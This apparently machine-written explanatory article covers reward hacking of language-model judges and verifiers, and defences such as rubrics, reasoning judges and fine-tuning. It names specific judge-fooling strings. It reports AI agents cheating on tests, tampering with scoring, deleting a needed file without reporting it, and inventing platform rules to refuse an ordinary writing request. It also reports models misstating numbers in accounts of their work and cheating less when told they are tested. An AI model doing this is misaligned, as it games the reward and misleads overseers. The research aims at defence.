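# Reward hacking of language-model judges, critics and verifiers, and the defences of structured rationales and independent review

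## How a language model's verdict becomes a reward

Developers train large language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a question, something scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For some questions a program can supply the score, for instance by checking a number against an answer key. For many others no such program exists, so developers have a second language model grade the answer. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives summarising long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between competing values as examples of tasks that a program cannot score.

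A grading model makes mistakes, and training can turn those mistakes into habits of the model it grades. This is called reward hacking. The measured score (the proxy reward) rises while the intended quality (the true reward) stays the same or falls. A student who finds that a tired examiner gives full marks to any essay with enough footnotes has found a gap between the two. A model in training can exploit such a gap without having learned what the grader was meant to reward, because the score alone decides which of its answers become more frequent.

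### Policies, judges, verifiers and critics

The model in training is the policy. A judge is a language model that reads the policy's answer and returns a verdict or a score, as when a model reads a cover letter and gives it seven out of ten. A verifier rules on correctness only, and it can be a judge or a program; checking whether somebody has added up a restaurant bill correctly is a verifier's job. A critic returns no score. It writes objections for the judge or the policy to read, such as the remark that a proposed itinerary leaves nine minutes to change trains. (Reinforcement learning has an older use of "critic", for a network that estimates future reward from a half-finished answer. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, use the word in that sense.)

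A reference-based judge compares an answer with a known correct one, whereas a reference-free judge has only the question and the answer. According to *CompassVerifier* (2025), reference-free judges usually score a single answer or choose the better of two, while reference-based judges have the simpler task of deciding whether an answer is right or wrong.

The verdict must then be converted into a number. In the simplest arrangement, an accepted answer receives a reward of 1 and a rejected one 0. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes how a judge can instead answer True or False to each of the developers' written criteria, with the policy receiving a criterion's weight for every True. Kenton and colleagues sample their judge eight times on each answer and average the verdicts, so six favourable votes give a reward of 0.75. In each case the training algorithm receives only the number, so the judge's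 written reasons affect the policy only through the score.

### Three ways of optimising against a judge

Most of the experiments on judge hacking use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, 64 in the original work and often 8 elsewhere, and the judge scores each one. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the group's standard deviation. The algorithm raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one. Limits on the size of each step, and often a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, keep the changes gradual. The updated policy then writes new answers for the next round.

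Take a group of 8 in which the judge accepts one answer and rejects seven. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so the accepted answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.354, or about 2.5, and each rejected answer has about −0.35. If the judge accepts six of the eight, the average rises to 0.75 and an accepted answer is worth only about 0.54. In general, when the judge accepts a share q of a group of 8, the advantage of an accepted answer is

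√( 7(1 − q) / (8q) ),

a formula that Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, use to explain when hacking starts. (It divides by the sample standard deviation. Shen and colleagues define GRPO with the population version, which gives 2.65 and 0.58 for the same two groups.) When the judge accepts all eight answers or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question.

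Under this formula, an accepted answer gets a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group are accepted. In the first ten steps of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, the judges that proved open to exploitation accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard questions, where an acceptance gave an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. They accepted 61% to 67% of answers to easy questions, where the advantage was 0.7 to 0.8. The formula has no term for whether the accepted answer was right. On a hard question, the only accepted answer in the group may well be one that fooled the judge, and it then receives the large advantage. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, concludes more generally that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

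A second method works from pairs of answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), known as DPO, takes two answers to the same question, one preferred and one not, and trains the policy on them directly, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Write π(a) for the probability that the policy gives to answer a, and π₀(a) for the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. For a preferred answer a⁺ and a rejected answer a⁻, DPO makes the quantity

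β [ log( π(a⁺) / π₀(a⁺) ) − log( π(a⁻) / π₀(a⁻) ) ]

larger, where the constant β sets how strongly the method ties the policy to its starting point. The preferences can come from people, but a judge can supply them too. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, has one model answer school mathematics questions and then judge its own answers without a reference; an answer it accepted, set beside one it rejected, makes a training pair. In its plain form DPO uses answers sampled from the starting model, while GRPO keeps sampling from the current one. Zhou narrows that difference by repeating the cycle, usually twice and in one experiment five times, with new answers each time.

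Best-of-N selection involves no training. The policy writes N answers, the judge scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Selection alone can concentrate errors, even though the policy never changes. Suppose one answer in a hundred contains an error that makes the judge score it above any answer without the error. A user who takes a single answer gets the error 1% of the time, but a user who takes the best of 64 gets it whenever at least one of the 64 contains it, which is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47% of the time. Researchers also like the method because it shows how a judge behaves under optimization pressure without the expense of a training run.

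### From learned reward models to language-model judges

The problem predates language-model judges. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in learned reward models, which are networks trained on comparisons between pairs of answers to output a single score. Human comparisons were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They generated 100,000 comparisons from its scores, trained smaller proxy models on them, and optimised policies against the proxies by reinforcement learning and by best-of-N selection. With more optimisation, the large model's score first rose along with the proxy's, then fell while the proxy's kept rising.

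Gao and colleagues also found that the true score follows a regular curve. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from its starting point. The true score followed d(α − βd) under best-of-N selection and d(α − β log d) under reinforcement learning, where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy's size and training data. More comparisons in the training data gave a better true score and less over-optimisation. Because the true score was itself another model's output, the curves describe how one model departs from another, and only by analogy how a model departs from human wishes.

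Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that do without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's preferences. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a limit on safe optimisation and test it with reward models of up to 4 billion parameters. They find that the gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the divergence that the developers allow. Beyond a divergence of about log M, further optimisation brings no gain and risks a loss. Because the logarithm grows so slowly, even a large increase in data supports only a little more optimisation.

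Researchers adopted language-model judges as a cheaper substitute for human evaluators. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. The use of judges then spread even to mathematics, where programs can check answers but only by rigid rules. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used checking programs. They almost never accepted a wrong answer, but on average they rejected 14% of the correct ones, because correct answers can take forms that the rules don't cover, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours". A language model handles such variation much better, but its flexibility also gives a policy more to exploit.

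### Why an accurate judge can fail in training

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, and it mixes two kinds of error. The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The judge's discrimination is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

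Suppose a judge is tested on 1,000 ordinary answers, of which 800 are correct. It accepts 768 of the correct answers and rejects 182 of the 200 wrong ones, so 950 of its verdicts are right and its accuracy is 95%. Of the 18 wrong answers it accepts, 10 are of one kind, such as a confident claim, with no working, that the result follows from a well-known theorem. The judge accepts every answer of this kind, but they make up only 1% of the test and so barely affect its measured accuracy. A developer then trains the policy against this judge until half of the policy's answers are of this kind and the rest are much as before.

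| 1,000 answers | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, correct | 768 | 32 | 800 |
| Before training, wrong | 18 | 182 | 200 |
| After training, correct | 388 | 16 | 404 |
| After training, wrong | 504 | 92 | 596 |

The judge still responds to each kind of answer as it did before. Its true-positive rate is still 96%, but its false-positive rate has risen from 9% to 85%, while its discrimination has fallen from 0.87 to 0.11 and its accuracy from 95% to 48%. The developer, who sees only the proxy reward, sees the acceptance rate rise from 79% to 89%, although the share of correct answers has halved. Zhou gives the general formula, in which the acceptance rate equals the policy's accuracy times the true-positive rate, plus its error rate times the false-positive rate. Training can raise the acceptance rate by increasing either term.

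Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to verify mathematical answers against a reference, and its accuracy on a fixed test set improved. Among answers that a checking program had rejected, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. They then used GRPO to train a policy, with rewards from a checking program backed up by this verifier. After about 450 steps, the reward diverged from the verdicts of GPT-4o, which served as an outside check, and the policy's accuracy later collapsed. Much of its output had become a single opening brace or long stretches of gibberish. No policy in these experiments hacked the original model, which was a less accurate verifier, but it also accepted such strings when the team tested them by hand. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies were too weak to find the flaw.

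Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison using the same starting policies for both judges. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (0.979 against 0.933), but on hard questions the policy exploited it in all three runs and exploited the original judge in one. They had first fine-tuned their small policy to produce the exploits, because it almost never did so unprompted. The runs therefore compare the judges under attack but don't measure how often attacks arise on their own. Lyu and colleagues argue that the danger depends on exposure, which is how often the policy produces an exploit multiplied by how often the judge accepts it, and that a test on ordinary answers measures neither factor.

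A judge can also miss a larger share of a policy's errors as the policy improves, even if the policy isn't exploiting the judge. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers without references and found that strong models' errors are harder to detect than weak models' errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a reference-free verifier that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. These measurements come from fixed sets of answers by different models. Gupta and Joshi consider it likely but unproven that the pattern also holds for a single model that improves during training. If it does, a judge's accuracy at the start of a run is a poor guide to its accuracy at the end.

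Researchers propose five main ways to keep a policy from exploiting its judge. The first is to improve the judging by using a more capable model and a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria that the judge checks one by one. The second is to require the judge to cite passages or give reasons in a prescribed form before it returns a score. The third is to replace the single judge with a panel of different models. Its proponents expect that an answer that fools one model will not fool the rest. The fourth is to add a critic that raises objections to the policy's answer. The judge then reads those objections alongside the answer. The fifth is to place safeguards outside the judge's verdict, using programs that test the answer, audits against hidden correct answers, and monitors that watch the training run.

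## The exploits observed so far

Developers choosing among these defences need to know how policies behave when a judge's score is their reward. The exploits observed so far differ mainly in the mistake the judge makes. The crudest mistake is accepting an empty answer.

### Credit for an answer with no content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this mistake when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training a policy, Qwen2.5-7B, on 30,000 questions. The judge, the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a reference and returned yes or no. Partway through, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its divergence from the starting model rose sharply. The team then gave the finished policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:" and the rest with similar openers, such as "Let's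 solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these replies correct.

To see how widespread the problem was, Zhao and colleagues assembled ten strings that contain no answer. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and six were openers such as "Solution" in several languages. They submitted each string as the answer to every question in five test sets, which ranged from grade-school arithmetic to competition mathematics and general knowledge. The judge always had the correct answer to compare against, and every acceptance counts as a false positive.

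| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst string and test set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier (specialised) | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with 20,000 truncated answers added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

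All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the rates for current ones may be quite different. The right-hand column matters more for training, because a policy needs only one string that works. General-Verifier, a model built to check answers, rejected most of the ten strings almost every time but accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of the competition problems. Tests on ordinary answers would have revealed little of this weakness. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders on ordinary answers almost as closely as GPT-4o did (a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.88 against 0.90), yet it accepted empty answers more than four times as often.

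Larger judges were not safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had low false-positive rates and good agreement on ordinary answers, but false-positive rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem instead of grading the answer. They noticed that Claude 4 sometimes solved the problem itself and compared the reference with its own solution instead of with the policy's answer. A judge that does this will accept any answer whenever its own solution is right.

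This explanation can be tested, because a judge can't solve a question it hasn't seen. When the team deleted the question from the prompt and left only the answer and the reference, Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate fell from 88% to zero on grade-school arithmetic and from 79% to 3% on MATH, which has harder school problems. Other results fit less well. On open-ended reasoning questions the rate fell only from 62% to 50%, though the judge couldn't have solved those unseen questions either. Self-solving should also produce more false positives on easy questions than on hard ones. Qwen2.5-72B shows that pattern, with 88% on the arithmetic and 54% on the competition problems. But Claude 4, the model in which the team had observed the behaviour, shows the opposite pattern, accepting 5% of the empty answers on the arithmetic and 28% on the competition problems. Zhao and colleagues present the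 explanation as a hypothesis, and it probably covers only some of the cases.

They also tried asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts. This lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average rate from 67% to 51% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 13% to 40%. A list of forbidden strings also looks unpromising. The team searched 1.5 million short texts for phrases close in meaning to three of the originals and tried six of them on GPT-4o. All six worked at least occasionally, and one worked on half of the arithmetic questions. Withholding the question from the judge helps in mathematics, but in many other subjects the judge needs it to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

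The most effective defence was more training data. Zhao and colleagues started from an existing set of 160,000 graded answers. They took 20,000 of its questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a worked solution to each, kept only the first sentence, and labelled it incorrect. Such sentences usually restate the task, and none contained any of the ten test strings. A judge fine-tuned on the combined set accepted almost no empty answers and agreed with human graders as well as GPT-4o did. The table suggests that fine-tuning on the original 160,000 answers alone prevented most of the false acceptances, although the fine-tuned judges also used a different prompt. Adding the truncated answers mainly removed those that remained. These tests used a fixed list of strings, whereas a policy in training can keep searching for new ones that fool the judge.

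Fine-tuning had the opposite effect in Huang and colleagues' experiments. The policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier with lone braces and gibberish, but did not exploit the original verifier, which was less accurate. Before it collapsed, the policy trained with the fine-tuned verifier reached a best average of 55.6 across six mathematics tests. Training with only programs that checked the answers had given 55.0, and using the original verifier to back up those programs had given 57.3. The more accurate verifier therefore gave a gain of only 0.6 points over the programs alone, compared with 2.3 for the original.

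Huang and colleagues then tested both verifiers on 13 kinds of worthless answer to 471 mathematics questions. Fine-tuning raised the acceptance rate from 22% to 35% for answers that open by asserting their own correctness, and from 5% to 16% for answers that contain instructions to the judge. But it lowered the rate for gibberish from 21% to 11%, even though gibberish was one of the two exploits that the policy found. Testing a verifier against attacks chosen in advance can evidently reveal that it is weak without predicting which weakness a policy will exploit.

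xVerify, another fine-tuned verifier, resisted these exploits. It returns a verdict without writing any reasoning first, and its 3-billion-parameter version accepted about 1% or less of the answers in each of the main categories. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy against it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's verdicts throughout. They argue that a misleading answer can steer reasoning written before the verdict, and that training on a simple right-or-wrong decision teaches a model to ignore irrelevant text. But omitting the reasoning isn't enough by itself, since the general-purpose judges in Zhao and colleagues' main test also replied with a single word, and some of them accepted most of the empty answers. The verifiers that resisted in both studies gave only a verdict and had been fine-tuned on labelled answers.

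The two studies also report very different false-positive rates for Qwen2.5-72B. The model accepted 0.4% of the empty symbols in Huang and colleagues' test, but in most of Zhao and colleagues' results it accepted between 18% and 91% of blank spaces and punctuation marks, depending on the test set and the mark. The studies used different prompts, questions and strings. A false-positive rate therefore applies to a model together with its prompt, and a developer who changes the prompt needs to measure it again.

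### Credit for form

A policy can also keep answering and change only how its answers look. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case found by accident during a project on teaching models to decline unanswerable questions. The project trained four models with four mixtures of reward, making 16 runs. In one run, a small model called Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and GPT-4o compared its answers with the references. Nothing unusual happened for about 400 steps. Over the next few hundred, the model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a different set of short factual questions, rose from about 5% to about 95%. None of the other 15 runs showed anything similar.

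GPT-4o graded both the training questions and SimpleQA, so an exploit of the judge learned in training would also raise the SimpleQA score. The jump looked at first like real learning that carried over to new questions, because SimpleQA had played no part in the training. Su became suspicious because the jump was so large and sudden, and wrote a simple program to check whether each answer contained the reference answer or its significant words.

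On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, the judge accepted 31.3% of the answers, but only 6.7% of all answers contained the reference answer, compared with 8.0% for the untrained model. About 85% of the accepted answers did not contain the reference answer. On HotpotQA, the judge accepted 50.7% of the answers, and 16.0% contained the reference answer. Su's summary gives the 6.7% as a share of accepted answers, but in the results table it is a share of all answers. Su doesn't explain why the judge accepted only 31.3% of the SimpleQA sample when the training curve shows 95%.

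Su ran the judge five times on the same answers, and it gave at least 95% of them the same grade every time, so the error was not due to chance. Some developers average repeated verdicts from one judge to get a steadier reward, but averaging would not have removed this error.

The policy had instead learned a style. On HotpotQA, 59% of its answers contained headings, against at most 22% in any other run, and 55% contained an invented "Key context" section, against at most 13%. The answers also used more bullet points and bold text and were much longer. To test whether this style raised the judge's grades, Su had GPT-4o rewrite several models' answers with headings and bullets, without changing their content, and had the same judge grade them again. The untrained model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and the other models that had not hacked the judge gained similar amounts.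 The hacked model's judged accuracy on HotpotQA fell by 4 points. Su takes this as a sign that the model's own style already suited the judge better than the new one.

That reading fits three of the four results for the hacked model. The exception is SimpleQA with GPT-4o as the rewriter, where the hacked model gained 10 points, almost as much as the others. The rewriting may also have changed more than the layout, since GPT-4o stores many more facts than a small model and Su reports no check that it left the answers unchanged. And a gain of 12 points is less than half the gap between the hacked model and the untrained one. Some of the rest may come from the invented context, which is more a matter of content than form.

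Su responded by simplifying the judge's prompt. The original was long, with worked examples and rules for special cases. In the new five-line prompt, Su asks the judge only to decide whether the two answers mean the same thing, and allows a one-word reply. Su has seen no reward hacking in many runs since. However, the new judge also has different sampling settings, so it isn't clear which change helped. The failure had appeared in only one run out of 16, so it may also simply be rare.

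Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) had a related problem in *Gaia2*, which tests agents (language models that carry out tasks by using software tools) in a simulated smartphone. One such task is rescheduling a meeting when a friend replies. A verifier compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a human-written list of correct actions. Programs check exact details like identification numbers and the order and timing of the actions. A language model judges only the parts that allow some freedom, such as the wording of a message.

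This division of labour made the verifier much more accurate. On 450 runs that people had labelled, 99% of the runs it accepted were correct, compared with 53% when a language model judged the whole run alone. But a policy still learned to exploit the free text by writing ever more complex strings of code, which overwhelmed the judge. The developers stopped this by adding a check on style.

### Verifiers that exploit their own reward

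Developers often train the verifier or critic by reinforcement learning too, so it has its own reward to exploit. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to critique a mathematical solution and end with True or False. They first fine-tuned it on example critiques, then used reinforcement learning to reward verdicts that matched the answer key. Most of the solutions in their data were wrong, and the verifier drifted towards calling every solution False.

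If 80 of 100 solutions are wrong, a verifier that always answers False is right 80% of the time without reading any of them. It accepts no solutions, correct or wrong, so its discrimination is zero. Under GRPO, it may also get stuck giving this answer. Yang and colleagues had the verifier write 16 critiques of each solution. Once all 16 end in False, every advantage is zero, and training does not push the verifier back towards assessing the solutions. A policy trained against such a verifier would also learn nothing, because its advantages would all be zero too.

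Yang and colleagues fixed this by training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. They also kept only questions that the answering model got right less than 60% of the time, so that the verifier would see more cases where correct answers were in the minority. When the finished verifier weighted the votes among 16 answers from a small model, the chosen answers were 58.2% accurate, compared with 55.7% for a plain majority vote and 55.5% for a verifier trained without reinforcement learning. Those gains come from the whole method, not just the balanced data.

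A verifier that rejects everything is easy to catch by looking at its verdicts, but critics that earn reward by writing at length or raising spurious objections are harder to catch.

### How often the newest models cheat

Most of the cases so far involve small policies and older judges. For the newest models, researchers have mainly measured how often agents cheat when a task gives them the chance. Cawley wrote in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (TechRadar, 6 December 2026) that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The article appears to be based on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety tests that the AI security company launched on 1 December.

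*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a reward-hacking test of 20 models and gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The test counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

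Rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan measured 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

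These numbers are only partly relevant to judge hacking. Gray Swan's test measures how often a policy produces an exploit, which is one of the two factors in exposure. A model that rarely cheats on such tasks could still drift into a style that its judge overrates, as Qwen3-4B did, because this doesn't require tampering or crossing a boundary.

A low cheating rate may also depend on whether the model recognises that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated and added one line to the prompt, stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The post describes a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

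The same post reports that an automatic grader flagged some of Fable 5.2's runs on another benchmark as cheating. At first peralice thought the flags were mistakes, because the model's account of its solutions sounded honest. But peralice then found that the numbers in the account differed slightly from those in the code, enough to change what the solution did. A judge that read only the model's account would also have missed this.

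Other audits have found much more cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, an audit for the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) reviewed 1,518 runs of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary prompts, 37.1% of the successful runs involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution or reading the answer from the test's own files. Excluding the cheated passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST had found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, so the measured rate may depend heavily on how thorough the search is. Telling the models not to cheat, with a list of forbidden actions and a threat of failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more often after a warning.

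The UK's AI Security Institute also tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which gives 13 older models tasks with natural shortcuts such as skipping a verification step, found that they exploited these shortcuts at rates between 0% and 13.9%. The audits count different behaviour on different tasks, so their results can't be combined into a single rate for current models or used to show a trend. Cybersecurity tasks may produce especially high rates because they reward a model for finding ways around obstacles.

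Cheating can also spread from one agent to another without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. The agents knew that work would be accepted if it passed a set of visible tests, which were an automated check rather than a language-model judge. With an empty record, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat.

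Vaid then changed only the label on the cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted", and most copied one labelled "rejected". When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents still cheated. That figure is hard to interpret without a matching baseline, because a third of the agents in the first experiment cheated without seeing an example. The effect of an acceptance was clearer, and it lasted. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

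When developers run many agents together, a false positive therefore does more harm than one wrong reward, because other agents can copy the accepted work immediately. Rejecting a cheat may not be enough if it stays in the shared record.

### The patterns by type of mistake

Experiments with rubrics, critics and other judges have revealed further patterns. The first seven rows below cover the cases above, and the last row is the only one where a program makes the mistake on its own.

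| The judge's mistake | Example | Where seen |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts an answer with no content | A lone punctuation mark, or "Thought process:" | Zhao and colleagues; Huang and colleagues |
| Believes an answer's claims about itself | An answer that opens by asserting that it is correct | Attack tests by Huang and colleagues |
| Takes layout for accuracy | Headings, bullets and invented "Key context" | Su |
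| Loses track of complicated material | Ever more complex strings of code | Froger and colleagues |
| Trusts a model's account of its work | Numbers that differ from those in the code | peralice, as a human reader |
| Gives the same verdict every time, because its own reward favours it | A verifier that calls every solution False | Yang and colleagues |
| Lets a cheat stand as an example | Agents that copy a teammate's accepted cheat | Vaid |
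| Gives partial credit too easily | An answer that meets part of a criterion and earns all of it | Training with rubrics |
| Believes an invented authority | An appeal to a usage policy that doesn't exist | Training with written criteria |
| Takes the quantity of reasons for their quality | Padded reasons | Judging of written reasons |
| Is swayed by a critic's length or persistence | Long critiques and spurious objections | Training of critics |
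| Responds to its own vocabulary | Boilerplate that repeats the judge's terms | Training against language-model judges |
| Finds a wrong argument convincing | A fluent solution with a false result | Zhou's experiments with school mathematics |
| Checks only what the tests cover (a program) | Work that passes the visible tests without doing the task | Vaid |

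## Stronger judges and written grading criteria

A careful human examiner would avoid most of these mistakes, so the simplest defence is a more careful judge. A judge that makes fewer errors accepts fewer exploits, and its rejections can train the policy to avoid exploits that it has tried.

Two common ways to get such a judge are to use a more capable model that reasons before it scores and to give the judge a rubric, which replaces one vague question (is this a good answer?) with several narrow ones. A rubric also lets developers see which criteria earned the credit, unlike a single score such as seven out of ten.

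### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether reasoning makes a judge safer to train against. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large model as a gold judge in place of human preferences. The gold judge, an open-weight reasoning model called gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of these scores. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores, and were then trained with reinforcement learning to match the scores more closely.

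The judges then supplied the rewards for three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, in GRPO runs of up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out requests but gave no rewards.

The policies hacked every non-reasoning judge. Most of them eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained against, while their gold scores rose for a time and then fell. A larger judge delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. Nor did a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which Liu and colleagues tried at four strengths with that judge. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, gold scores kept rising. They rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. (The smallest reasoning judge only made the hacking milder.)

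The late jump was also an exploit. One test prompt was a request for at least 350 words on habits to change to become successful. The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge refused, claiming that platform rules forbade it to write text. It then printed a marker for the end of the response, added a note that the response had correctly refused, and wrote out invented rules banning exactly this request. The gold judge treated the invented rules as real and gave the refusal a 9. Liu and colleagues read 100 of this policy's outputs and found the same strategy throughout.

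The gold judge's prompt already included a rule to look for answers crafted to win a high score, but in its reasoning about the refusal, the judge concluded that there was no adversarial content. Liu and colleagues rewrote the prompt several times to target this trick, and the judge still missed it.

The trick also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. In Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, second only to OpenAI's o3 among the early-2025 models compared, but 39.1% on the harder technical questions. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical questions. Its outputs added requirements to the user's request, and its answers met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements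 as the user's own, which favoured the policy's answers over the baseline's. The two Qwen policies scored lower, so the starting policy matters as well as the judge.

Liu and colleagues trained several variants to find out what made the reasoning judges different. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Fine-tuned judge | Agreement | Gold scores of its policies |
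|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Showed similar hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Showed similar hacking |
| 8B, imitating brief reasoning (about 43 tokens) | 79.9 | Showed severe hacking |
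| 8B, imitating medium reasoning (about 200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better, but below the two judges below |
| 4B, imitating full reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, imitating full reasoning (about 980 tokens) | 89.3 | High |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether policies would hack it. The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, but the policies trained with it still hacked it. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed in agreement by less than one point, yet policies hacked only one of them.

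Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential and that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning may be critical. Their results could also mean that a judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning inherits its weaknesses, so an exploit that works on the imitating judge also raises the gold score. The other judges had weaknesses that the gold judge didn't share, so gold scores fell when policies exploited them. Inherited weaknesses can't fully explain the results, because the exploit also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. The slow early rise may have been real improvement, but only language models scored it.

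### How a rubric becomes a reward

In that experiment the rubric was extra guidance for a judge that still gave one overall score. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, the judge rules on each criterion separately and a formula combines the verdicts. Each criterion k has a weight wₖ, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for a fault. The verdict gₖ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. The reward is

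R = [ Σ₊ wₖ gₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ| (1 − gₖ) ] / Σ |wₖ|,

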